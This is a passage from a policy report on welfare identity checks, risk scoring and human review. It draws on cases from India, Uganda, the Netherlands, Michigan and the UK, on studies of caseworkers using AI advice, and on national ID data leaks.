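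Error rates also differ between groups. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019, false acceptances were often 10 to 100 times more common for some groups than for others. False rejections varied less between groups. They become more common as the stored photograph ages.

### The other links

A matching fingerprint does not help if another part of the system fails. RICE Institute's *Aadhaar biometrics and the PDS in Jharkhand* argues that fingerprint checks at ration shops depend on the machine, the remote server, the fingerprint reader and the internet connection all working at once. In a 2017 Hyderabad study cited by IDR, an Indian development journal, 66 percent of households reported trouble with at least one of five components. The authority that runs Aadhaar acknowledged more than 54 hours of downtime in 2023.

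Face checks often also require a phone, because the system sends a one-time code to the number on the person's ID record. In The News Minute's *Facial recognition on Poshan app*, technology researcher Srikanth Lakshmanan estimates that keeping a linked number active costs 2,500 to 3,000 rupees a year. Many women share a phone with a husband who takes it to work.

The ID record also has to exist and be up to date. An agency should log why each check failed, because an old photograph, a disconnected phone number and a weak signal need different remedies.

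### Face recognition for take-home rations

India's child nutrition programme works through about 1.4 million village childcare centres, called anganwadis. Their workers give take-home rations to pregnant women, breastfeeding mothers and children aged six months to three years, and record this in the Poshan Tracker app. According to a ministry timeline in 5 Dariya News, the government piloted face recognition in the app in August 2024 and extended it nationwide that December, but did not yet make it compulsory. An order of 30 May 2025 required a face check at every distribution from 1 July and at registration from 1 August.

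Until then, workers could skip the check. Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women's nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion* reports that the government removed the app's "skip" option, and that workers received messages on 30 June telling them to reinstall the app.

A woman must first complete an electronic identity check (e-KYC) using her Aadhaar number, a one-time code and a photograph. The ministry says she does this only once, and that the monthly face match can then take place offline. But a worker in Delhi told Down To Earth that she had to repeat the code and the photograph at every distribution. News Nation's *Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries* reports that the app checks a parent's or guardian's face for children up to six, so a mother's failed match can also keep her child from receiving food.

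*AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a woman in Jharkhand who lost her rations ten weeks after giving birth. Her Aadhaar photograph was eight years old, and the phone linked to her number was with her husband in Delhi. Another woman, in Bihar, was nine months pregnant and had gone four months without rations. She twice travelled to a government office to update her photograph, and both times staff told her the server was down.

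Workers have to guess how to get the software to accept a face. One in Bihar asked a woman to take off her scarf. BOOM's *When a face scan decides who eats and who keeps their job* describes another worker who suggested putting a scarf on, because the woman being scanned had worn one in her stored photograph.

An analysis of the app for Rizwan's article found that it contains Google's ML Kit, which can detect a face in a picture but can't tell whose it is. Decode's *India's Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* (2026) explains that a second, undisclosed system does the matching. Outsiders therefore don't know that system's threshold or either of its error rates. The ministry has not mentioned any independent audit of them.

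These reports show that the check has kept food from women who were entitled to it, but not how often. Rizwan suggests that more than a million women could lose rations if one centre in ten had as many failures as the one in Bihar, where eight women had been removed. The article gives no evidence for the one-in-ten assumption. Decode also surveyed 163 workers, and three-quarters reported frequent network failures during the checks, but this doesn't measure how many women went without food.

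### What the official figures count

The ministry's main measure is the share of eligible people who have completed e-KYC and face matching. Kashmir Life's *98.30 Per Cent e-KYC, Face Matching Achieved in Jammu Kashmir* reports that this share rose from 70.82 percent in July 2025 to 97.87 percent in June 2026. Several answers to parliament give the counts behind the later percentages, and these are less reassuring.

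| Date | Eligible people | Completed | Share | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | 49.1 million | 36.9 million | 75.12% | 12.2 million |
| 30 November 2025 | 47.7 million | 44.4 million | 93.18% | 3.3 million |
| June 2026 | 43.7 million | 42.8 million | 97.87% | 0.9 million |

Between November and June, the completion rate rose by almost 5 points while the number of people who had completed the check fell by about 1.6 million. The rate rose only because the number of eligible people fell faster, by about 4 million. Some of that drop is ordinary turnover, since children grow too old for the rations and women stop breastfeeding, and the ministry may have changed how it counts active beneficiaries. But removing people who fail the face check also raises the rate, and workers told Rizwan that supervisors had instructed them to replace people who repeatedly failed with others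 who could pass.

Completion rates also vary widely between states. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) gives 99.94 percent for Karnataka, 90.91 percent for neighbouring Kerala and 74.99 percent for Arunachal Pradesh. Someone who passes on the tenth attempt counts as completed, and someone removed from the rolls isn't counted, so Karnataka's software may reject more than six people in 10,000.

Figures for food handed out are much lower. Madhukalya reports in *2.79 crore anganwadi kids avail benefits of Take-Home Ration scheme* that 27.9 million of 47.3 million people had received rations through face recognition by December 2025. The article gives this as 52.68 percent, although the two counts imply 59 percent. Rizwan concludes that nearly half of those eligible had been locked out.

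That conclusion goes too far. Rizwan's own reporting describes many centres in Jharkhand that had received no supplies for two months, where women still had to come in for scans to stay on the rolls. Other people may have received food without a face match, or not come to collect it. For the wider nutrition programme, the Press Information Bureau's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) counts 89.3 million people registered in May 2026, of whom just over 55 million received food for at least 15 days. Some of the rest, such as babies under six months, weren't due any. Kesharwani's *Anganwadis* describes figures from Madhya Pradesh in which Aadhaar verification reached 99.93 percent while the share of people receiving food fell.

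### The ministry's defence

The Ministry of Women and Child Development introduced the check to ensure that rations reach only the registered person, and to remove duplicate and invented entries. This is a reasonable aim, because a dishonest worker could sell the food. The ministry's answer to parliament, *Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme* (2025), also says that the programme has no entry barriers. The ministry has not published how much fraud the check has prevented.

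The remedies for failed checks include an offline mode, training, a helpline and a module that lets a woman nominate someone to collect her rations. The offline mode helps when the network is down, and the nominee helps when she can't travel. Neither is designed for a woman who is at the centre but whose face doesn't match. Since February 2026, pregnant and breastfeeding women have been able to register with other documents, but only with a supervisor's approval.

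The ministry also told parliament that workers can still hand out rations without face recognition, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Records 89 Per Cent Take-Home Ration Beneficiary Verification Under FRS*. That is hard to reconcile with the removal of the "skip" option. Policy may allow it, but workers may not be able to find the option in the app, or may be afraid to use it. One supervisor warned in a message that the next month's supplies would depend on how many people were authenticated by face. A worker who gave rations to someone without a match would then have less food for everyone else.

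Members of parliament have asked how many people received their food late or not at all because of these checks. In August 2026 South First reported that the ministry had answered with the completion rate instead, without saying whether the 932,322 people who hadn't completed the check in June received food some other way. Complaints to the helpline don't show how many people were affected either, because its records don't separate workers' complaints from beneficiaries', and women who had lost their rations told Rizwan they didn't know the helpline existed.

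In *Automating Exclusion*, Kishwar and Goyal (2026) want the government to publish refusal rates and make face recognition optional. Workers' unions challenged the system in the Bombay High Court in December 2025. In earlier cases about Aadhaar, the same court had ordered that grain be distributed regardless of problems with linking, and held that technology must not become a condition of the scheme.

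### Fingerprints, ration cards and Uganda's national ID

A June 2017 survey by Drèze and colleagues found that widows, elderly people and manual workers had particular trouble with fingerprint checks. The survey covered randomly selected households in 32 villages across eight districts of Jharkhand. *Aadhaar that doesn't exclude* (Kotwal and Ramaswami, 2018) cites the survey's estimate that exclusion errors were as high as 20 percent where every sale needed a fingerprint.

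The fingerprint checks didn't cause all of that, since about 15 percent of households in the randomised study received nothing in a given month even without the machines. The 2017 survey is better evidence about the kind of fraud that continued. Researchers asked households how much grain they had received before the change and in May 2017. The Wire reports that the two amounts were mostly identical, which suggests that dealers were still keeping back part of each ration.

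India has since extended identity checks to everyone listed on a ration card. Normally one member of a household gives a fingerprint to collect the food, so the government worried that other names on the card might be duplicates or belong to ineligible people. In March 2025 it told states to finish checking every member by the end of April or risk losing subsidies and grain. By then, IDR reports, 75.69 percent of cardholders nationally had completed the check, but only 6.6 percent in Delhi had.

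Migrant workers had particular trouble. A rule from June 2024 let them complete the check at any ration shop in the country. But when the research group LibTech interviewed migrants from Latehar, in Jharkhand, in May 2025, a painter said staff at a Mumbai shop had told him to go back to his village. A construction worker in Tripura had passed the check, but her home state's website never showed it. Odisha suspended rice for more than 2 million people who had not completed theirs. These people may have had readable fingerprints and still failed because of where they worked or how two states exchanged data.

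In Uganda, many people failed the identity check before any software compared their faces or fingerprints. The government required the national ID for the Senior Citizens' Grant, a pension for people aged 80 and over, and public health centres also asked patients for it. In 2021, New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice and two Ugandan groups reported that up to a third of adults had no card. They described health workers turning patients away, and elderly people who couldn't get the pension because their cards gave the wrong date of birth.

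Better matching would not have helped them. An agency that requires an ID also needs a way to serve people who don't have one, for example by accepting a baptism record or the word of two neighbours. For some services, it may not need to know who the person is. Muralidharan and colleagues give the example of vaccination campaigns, where reaching as many people as possible can matter more than identifying each one.

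### A 2 percent failure rate

Suppose 2 percent of identity checks in the example programme fail each month and the office has no fallback. If failures are random, a household has a 78.5 percent chance (0.98¹²) of passing all twelve monthly checks in a year. The other 21.5 percent, about 215,000 households, miss at least one payment a year. Most miss only one, and about 1,500 miss three or more.

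If a monthly identity check always fails for the same 2 percent of one million households, 20,000 households get nothing all year and the other 980,000 never notice a problem. If the failures fall on different households each month, the dashboard shows the same monthly failure rate and the total is still 240,000 missed payments a year. The first case does much more harm, because a family may be able to borrow for one month but not for twelve.

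The agency can tell whether failures are random or permanent by following the 20,000 households that failed in January. About 400 will fail again in February if failures are random, and all 20,000 will if they are permanent. Real programmes fall in between, but worn fingerprints and old photographs make repeated failures likely. A second attempt in better light may fix a bad image, but it won't help a woman whose face has changed since she was photographed eight years ago. Each retry also gives an impostor another chance.

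### Choosing a fallback

A fallback has to work during the same visit and without the part that just failed. The one-time phone codes at India's ration shops often failed because few recipients had a reliable phone number correctly linked to Aadhaar, as Muralidharan and colleagues report. For wages and pensions in Andhra Pradesh, officials took fingerprints on paper or had trusted local officials vouch for recipients, which appears to have reduced exclusion significantly.

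| Fallback | When it helps | Main fraud risk | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual override, where staff check other evidence and pay | Any link fails | Staff record a payment to someone absent and keep it | Staff member, reason, evidence, claimant's signature or paper fingerprint |
| Trusted nominee who collects for the claimant | She can't travel, or her own biometrics never work | The nominee keeps the benefit | Who chose the nominee, and how many people that nominee serves |
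| Offline code, printed in advance and valid once | No phone or network | Someone steals the codes or buys them cheaply | Serial number, date of issue, date and place of use |
| Serve now and check later | An outage, or a match in doubt | Someone collects twice before the offices compare records | Time, place, device and result of the later check |

An office could combine these fallbacks, using offline codes during an outage and a manual override when a face match fails. If the same person fails the check twice, the office should offer her a permanent alternative so that she doesn't have to fail every month before she gets her money.

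Kotwal and Ramaswami describe a plan from the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh that would have made most monthly checks unnecessary. An agency independent of the ration shops would have checked each household's biometrics once a year and given it bar-coded coupons to exchange for food. The agency would have earned more by serving more households, which gave it a reason not to turn people away. The government abandoned the plan just before launch, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked. The coupons would not have stopped dealers from handing over less grain than they owed.

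Fraud is the usual objection to a fallback. Suppose a share *q* of the payments made through it are wrong and, as before, wrongly stopping one entitled household does *r* times as much harm as one wrong payment. The fallback does less harm than refusing everyone who fails the check if *q* is less than *r*/(1 + *r*). That limit is 50 percent if the two errors are equally harmful and 83 percent if *r* is 5. If the agency made a payment after each of the 20,000 failed checks and one payment in ten was wrong, it would make 2,000 wrong payments and 18,000 right ones.

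The share of wrong payments may grow once dishonest staff learn how the fallback works, so the agency has to keep measuring it. Each month, it could contact a random sample of 400 people listed in the log as paid through the fallback and ask whether they received the money. If 10 percent of the sampled payments are wrong, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

The system should log each claim when a person first attempts it, before the identity check returns a result. It should then record one of three outcomes: the person received the benefit at that visit, received it later, or did not receive it. India's members of parliament have been asking for the number of claims with each of the last two outcomes. A printed receipt for every failed check would also help, because a dealer can falsely tell a customer that her fingerprint failed and keep her food.

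The agency can use the log to find offices that behave unusually, but it shouldn't set a target for how rarely they use the fallback. If 2 percent of checks fail, an office that serves 500 households should expect about 10 failures a month. If it uses the fallback 60 times, an inspector should look for both theft and a broken camera. An inspector should also visit any office that reports no failures. If failures are random, that should happen in only about one month in 24,000, so the staff are probably either sending people away without recording it or getting around the check.

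## Giving risk scores and AI advice to staff who can disagree

A claimant who passes the identity check may still file a claim that looks wrong. No agency can investigate every claim, so many use a risk score to choose which ones staff will check. As a safeguard, a person usually makes the final decision. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, staff reviewed the high scores, but the rules gave them little room to prevent harm. Michigan used software to accuse people of fraud for almost two years, and no one checked most of its findings.

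### How past investigations shape a risk score

Engineers take past claims that investigators labelled correct or wrong and list what the agency knew about each one at the time, such as income, household size and recent changes of address. A simple model multiplies each of these features by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights so that claims labelled wrong tend to have high totals. The model then converts the total for a new claim to a risk score between 0 and 1, and the agency ranks claims by score and sends the highest to staff.

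A score of 0.6 should mean that about six in ten such claims are wrong. Whether it does depends on the labels from past investigations, and officials rarely chose those claims at random. In the example programme, two districts each have 10,000 households, of which 3 percent aren't entitled. Officials distrust the first district and investigate 2,000 households there, but only 200 in the second. They find 60 wrong claims in the first and 6 in the second.

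If the engineers label every uninvestigated claim as correct, the first district seems to have an error rate of 0.6 percent and the second 0.06 percent. The model will treat households in the first district as ten times as risky, although the true rates are equal. The agency then sends more investigators there, finds more wrong claims and adds them to the next year's training data. In general, if a share *p* of claims is wrong everywhere and officials investigate a share *s* of a group's claims, the group's apparent error rate is *ps*, so the apparent rates differ between groups only because officials investigated some groups more than others.

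Training the model only on investigated claims would solve the problem in this example, since 60 out of 2,000 and 6 out of 200 are both 3 percent. It wouldn't help if officials had picked households within each district on a hunch, or had recorded a missing payslip as fraud for one family and as a mistake for another. Deleting a sensitive field such as nationality doesn't remove the bias either, because a postcode can stand in for it. Amsterdam adjusted its training data to reduce bias but still found bias in its pilot.

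The best remedy is to investigate a random sample of claims. A sample of 5,000 households from the example programme would include about 150 that aren't entitled. That is few for training a model, but enough to check whether claims with high scores are more likely to be wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

If a model flags the widow from the example programme because her bank balance jumped, a caseworker who phones her may learn that the money was an insurance payment for her husband's funeral. To clear the flag, the caseworker needs time to call, access to information the model lacks, and the authority to overrule the score. The caseworker also needs to know that overruling it won't count against her.

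*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar conditions. It adds that staff should train on cases the system is known to have got wrong, and should see the system's confidence and limits when they make a decision. It also warns about targets for the number of cases closed, which penalise staff who stop to investigate.

Fear of blame can also discourage staff from overruling a score. A caseworker who clears a flagged claim is responsible if it turns out to be fraudulent, but she can blame the software if she follows a wrong score. Telangana gave officials another reason to defer to the system by requiring reasons and evidence only from those who overruled it. An agency should ask for the same written reasons whether staff follow a score or overrule it. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people examine a decision more thoroughly when they expect to answer for it.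 *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that people rely more on automated advice under time pressure.

Agencies often promise human review without showing that these conditions hold. According to an official algorithm register, caseworkers have the final say over Avola, a tool that supports benefit decisions. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because staff and their managers may treat the output as neutral and objective.

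### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates, and settles the amount later. From 2013 it scored applications with a self-learning model and had staff check those with the highest scores. Between March 2016 and October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials also used nationality when they investigated suspected organised fraud.

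In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The benefit depends on lawful residence, so the tax authority didn't need to know whether someone was Dutch. Amnesty International later found that staff who reviewed a high-scoring application weren't told why it had scored high. Without an explanation, a reviewer can look for problems in the file but can't tell whether it was selected for a good reason.

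The recovery rule then turned small faults into large debts. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, a family with a €15,000 bill might receive a benefit of 80 percent, or €12,000, and owe the other €3,000. If the parents could prove only €2,500 of their share, their proven costs of €14,500 would justify a benefit of €11,600. A proportionate rule would recover the €400 difference, but the tax authority would demand the full €12,000.

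The Council of State, the highest administrative court for benefit cases, accepted this strict reading of the law until October 2019. The tax authority also recorded some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, then refused them an affordable repayment plan.

The model was only partly to blame for the affair. Many cases began when investigators suspected a childcare agency and stopped the benefits of the parents who used it. The model made some families more likely to be checked, and the recovery rule made any fault ruinous. Even a careful reviewer who found only a €500 gap had to apply that rule. Human review could have worked only if reviewers had also been allowed to recover a proportionate amount.

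### Compensating the Dutch families

The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, but compensation is still unfinished. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that about 70,000 people have come forward and the government has recognised about 44,000 of them as victims. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, was one of the officials who warned early about the injustice, when she was a government lawyer.

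Recognised parents get at least €30,000. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to parliament, puts the average at about €40,400 after a full assessment. The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, including just over €1.7 billion in this standard compensation. The total also includes debt relief, practical support and administration. The government expects to need no more than €11.6 billion.

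The compensation scheme has wrongly rejected some parents and compensated others who did not qualify. According to the same answers, a quick first test rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose seven sources said that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. At €30,000 each, that is at least €600 million. Senior officials ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims.

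The finance ministry didn't explicitly deny the figure, but said it couldn't reach a sound conclusion without reassessing every file. It doesn't plan to reclaim the money. If NRC's sources are right, only about 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims, though that number would exclude any victims who never applied.

Delays in compensation have added to the harm. By the end of 2025, courts had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and the office had missed 14,083 of those deadlines. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had claimed additional damages, and the government had settled about 3,300 of those claims.

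The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. In September 2026, Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* reported that the foundation handling many of the damage claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675. At that pace, it would complete about 4,500 settlements over the following 15 months instead of 10,100.

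The number of people owed money may also grow. In December 2026, three members of parliament asked the government about a November ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide fraud cases in October 2013. The software compared claims with the wages that employers reported. Like Robodebt, it sometimes averaged people's earnings. When the records differed, it sent the claimant multiple-choice questions, often through an online account that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. If the claimant didn't reply in time, the software could issue a finding of fraud by itself.

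A wage discrepancy shows at most that a payment was wrong. A finding of fraud requires a judgment about the person's intent, which MiDAS inferred from silence or a ticked box. The penalty was up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest. According to the Michigan Attorney General (2022), claimants alleged that the state had wrongly taken paychecks, tax refunds and other assets without due process. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the system also searched six years of earlier claims, so some cases dated back to 2007.

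The practice ended in August 2015. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reported that the system had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases and that the state's initial review found a 93 percent error rate. According to InsuranceNewsNet, this rate applied to findings no human had reviewed. It also reports more than 20,000 false findings. At a 93 percent error rate, that is consistent with the state having reviewed about 22,000 cases by then, fewer than half of the total.

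The state's review, finished later in 2017, found that 85 percent of 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44 percent of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. With that error rate, staff involvement wasn't an adequate safeguard against false accusations. It probably helped, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much.

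Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, only 8 percent of appeals upheld the finding of fraud. People who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, so this doesn't measure the error rate for all findings. The auditor also found that the agency hadn't given proper notice in 2014, which kept people from appealing on time.

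The state settled a federal lawsuit in early 2017 and agreed to reverse wrongful findings. A lawyer for the claimants expected more than 35,000 people to benefit. In a second case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the claimants could receive damages, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million.

Only people whose assets the state seized on or after 9 March 2015 could share in that money, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Michigan Public (2022) adds that this had to be the first seizure, so a man whose wages the state had begun taking in 2014 would get nothing from the fund. The judge approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began, and called it a "100 percent settlement or better" for those the lawyers could represent (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*,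 2024).

MiDAS was a simpler form of automation than a learned model. Even if a learned model found fraud more accurately, someone would still need to establish intent before the agency imposed a penalty.

### Do officials follow the advice?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands to test the common worry that officials do whatever a computer recommends, a tendency called automation bias. In the first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Those who believed that an algorithm had made the prediction didn't follow it more than those who believed that a human expert had.

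Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm or a person, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence. Officials who are free to disagree with a score may do so mostly for people they already trust, and a biased score then does the most damage to everyone else.

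The pattern disappeared in a third experiment, run with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits affair became a national scandal. The researchers suggest the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't separate the scandal's effect from the effects of other differences between civil servants and the earlier participants.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers followed advice that agreed with their own professional judgment, and explanations of the advice did not change their trust in it. Adding an explanation to a risk score may therefore not make staff examine the score more critically.

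Evidence from real offices also suggests that staff do not blindly follow risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline, some of whom saw miscalculated scores because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They could also see information about the family, which gave them a chance to notice the errors.

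Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from transcripts of their discussions that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored the middle ones, and rarely changed a decision to match a score. They argued that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and lacked context. Snow likewise found from interviews with frontline officials that most combined such tools with their own judgment, some ignored them, and few deferred to them.

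However, child welfare staff discuss individual families at length, and a benefits clerk with a queue of thousands may not. Disagreement also doesn't always improve a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which showing people a risk score in pretrial cases didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions increased racial disparities.

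Telling staff how often a system is wrong may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. They responded more to signs that confidence was justified, such as error rates and testing, than to whether the advice came from AI.

### Caseworkers using generative AI

A chatbot gives staff fluent prose instead of a number, which can make its mistakes harder to notice. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food-aid programme.

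A control group of 31 caseworkers worked without suggestions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and controlled how many were wrong, so the chatbot's accuracy varied by caseworker, from 53 to 100 percent.

| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

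The chatbot helped on average, but its wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38 percent without the chatbot and 18.5 percent with the wrong suggestion. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, from 75 to about 30 percent, as wrong suggestions led caseworkers to miss questions they would have answered correctly alone.

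Caseworkers also rejected good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly. They said they followed about 70 percent of suggestions, and this rate didn't vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their estimates of its accuracy barely correlated with its true accuracy (0.04). The overrule rate of about 30 percent mostly reflected how willing each person was to agree, so it is weak evidence of healthy independence.

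The test used hypothetical questions, and 37 percent of participants failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are often distracted too. Excluding them didn't change the direction of the results. The median answer took 37 seconds with the chatbot and 38 without it, so the chatbot saved almost no time.

Use in ordinary work was modest. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot of a real chatbot with 61 caseworkers. About 65 percent of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and use declined over time. Some of these researchers work for Nava, the company that built the chatbot. One of them also co-wrote the study by Gosciak and colleagues, which found the chatbot 85 percent accurate on the study's questions.

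Britain's Home Office has gone further with asylum claims, which carry higher stakes than most benefits. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises interview transcripts for the officials who decide. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a minister's answer to parliament, reports that officials reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster with the tool, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49.

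According to another government answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, specialists checked every summary before the pilot and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The time savings therefore came from summaries that had already been checked, and an agency that copies the tool without the checkers can't count on the same result.

According to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), the Home Office introduced the summaries more widely in April 2026. Drawing on documents that the Open Rights Group obtained, he reports that 45 of 203 summaries (22 percent) failed a check. The checks may have used different standards, so the two rates don't prove that quality fell. Applicants can correct the interview record but never see the summary. An official who reads only the summary has no independent evidence for disagreeing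 with it.

Language models also tend to give confident answers when a file contains too little evidence for a decision. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), a collaboration with Colorado's labour department, examines this problem in unemployment claims, where establishing the facts was the main bottleneck during the pandemic. An assistant that lists what is missing from the file would address that bottleneck and leave the caseworker to ask the claimant for it.

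### What genuine review costs

The record match described earlier produced 47,900 flags in the example programme, 19,400 of them wrong. If each review takes 45 minutes, reviewing every flag takes 35,925 hours, or about 22 full-time staff working 1,600 hours a year. If each review takes 5 minutes, 2.5 staff are enough, but each of them must decide 96 cases in an eight-hour day. The review is then nominal, because staff have time to read the score and agree with it, but not to phone a claimant or look up a car registration.

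If review costs 50 an hour, an invented figure, the careful review costs about 1.8 million and the quick one 200,000. Suppose careful reviewers clear 80 percent of the wrong flags. Then 15,520 entitled households avoid losing 100 a month each, or about 1.55 million a month in total. Switching to the quick review would save 1.6 million, but those households would lose more than that in under two months.

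The figure of 22 staff assumes that flags arrive evenly over the year. If the agency runs one annual match and wants every case reviewed within a month, it needs about 270 people for that month. Otherwise it should run the match in batches small enough for its staff to handle. An agency that can afford only 2.5 reviewers can properly review about 5,300 flags a year, and should not act on the rest.

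### Detecting nominal review

A low overrule rate is a warning sign. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) judges whether oversight is real by how often reviewers are recorded rejecting recommendations. But the chatbot experiment suggests that this isn't enough, because people can disagree often but in the wrong cases. The invented figures below show three kinds of review applied to the 47,900 flags.

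| Reviewers | Wrong flags overruled | Correct flags overruled | Overall overrule rate | Entitled households still stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve nearly everything | 2% | 2% | 2% | 19,012 |
| Disagree at random | 30% | 30% | 30% | 13,580 |
| Examine the evidence | 80% | 10% | 38% | 3,880 |

Reviewers who disagree at random spare some entitled households, but about 40 percent of the households whose benefits they stop are entitled, the same share as with no review. That share falls to 13 percent when reviewers examine the evidence.

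To tell these apart, the agency can plant cases whose answers it already knows. It might take 200 files of claimants whom investigators have confirmed as entitled, change the names, attach high scores and mix them into the queue. It should also plant 200 files of ineligible claimants, because otherwise a reviewer who clears everyone would seem to make no mistakes. If staff clear 50 of the 200 entitled claimants, they catch 25 percent of wrong flags, give or take 6 percentage points.

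Staff should know that the agency plants cases, but not which ones. With 22 reviewers, each would see only about nine of the entitled files, too few to judge one person fairly. A poor result is better evidence about workload, training or access to information than about any one reviewer. Disciplining individuals for it would bring back the penalty that discourages staff from disagreeing.

The agency can also hide the score from reviewers in a random tenth of flagged cases. If they confirm 95 percent of flags when they see the score and 60 percent when they don't, the score is leading them to confirm many flags that they wouldn't confirm on the evidence alone. The agency can decide where to look first by checking logs of how long each case stayed open and whether anyone opened the supporting documents.

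If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the agency should stop cutting benefits based on these flags until it fixes the review.

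## Preparing for data breaches, misdirected payments and outages

A claimant can pass every check and still go unpaid if her money goes to the wrong account or the agency's computers are down. Someone with her leaked identity number might also claim in her name. Shared infrastructure makes each of these faults more damaging, because many services rely on the same identity number, account link and data centre.

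Suppose 20 services each run their own system, and each system has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a year. On average, 0.2 services fail a year. If all 20 share one system with the same 1 percent chance, the average is still 0.2, but either none fail or all 20 fail at once. A family that loses one benefit for a month may get by on the others, but not if they all stop on the same day.

A shared system can still be the better choice because a government can afford to protect one system more carefully than 20. If better protection reduces the chance of failure to 0.2 percent, the average falls to 0.04. The agency then needs a plan for the rare month when everything stops.

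### Leaks of national ID records

In June 2023 a security researcher, Viktor Markopoulos, came across Bangladeshi citizens' records in ordinary search results. The website of the government's birth and death registration office was exposing names, phone numbers and national ID numbers, reportedly for about 50 million people. Markopoulos wrote to the government's cybersecurity team but got no reply, and officials secured the data only after the press reported the leak in July. The minister responsible said nobody had hacked the site and blamed its technical weaknesses.

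In March 2024, investigators told Pakistan's interior ministry that the data of 2.7 million people had leaked through the national ID authority's offices in Karachi, Multan and Peshawar between 2019 and 2023. They recommended disciplining the officials involved and replacing outdated technology.

In January 2018, a newspaper reporter in India paid 500 rupees for a login that returned the name, address, phone number and photograph attached to any Aadhaar number she entered. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, denied a breach, saying the biometrics were safe, and filed a police complaint naming the reporter. Welfare programmes had also published Aadhaar numbers. In 2017 the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, estimated that four government portals had exposed 130 to 135 million Aadhaar numbers, many alongside bank details.

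The figures for Bangladesh and India are the number of records that outsiders could reach, and nobody knows how many they copied. In all three countries the data leaked through ordinary access, such as a public web page or a staff login. Stronger protection for the central database would not have prevented these leaks, because thousands of offices need to look people up in it.

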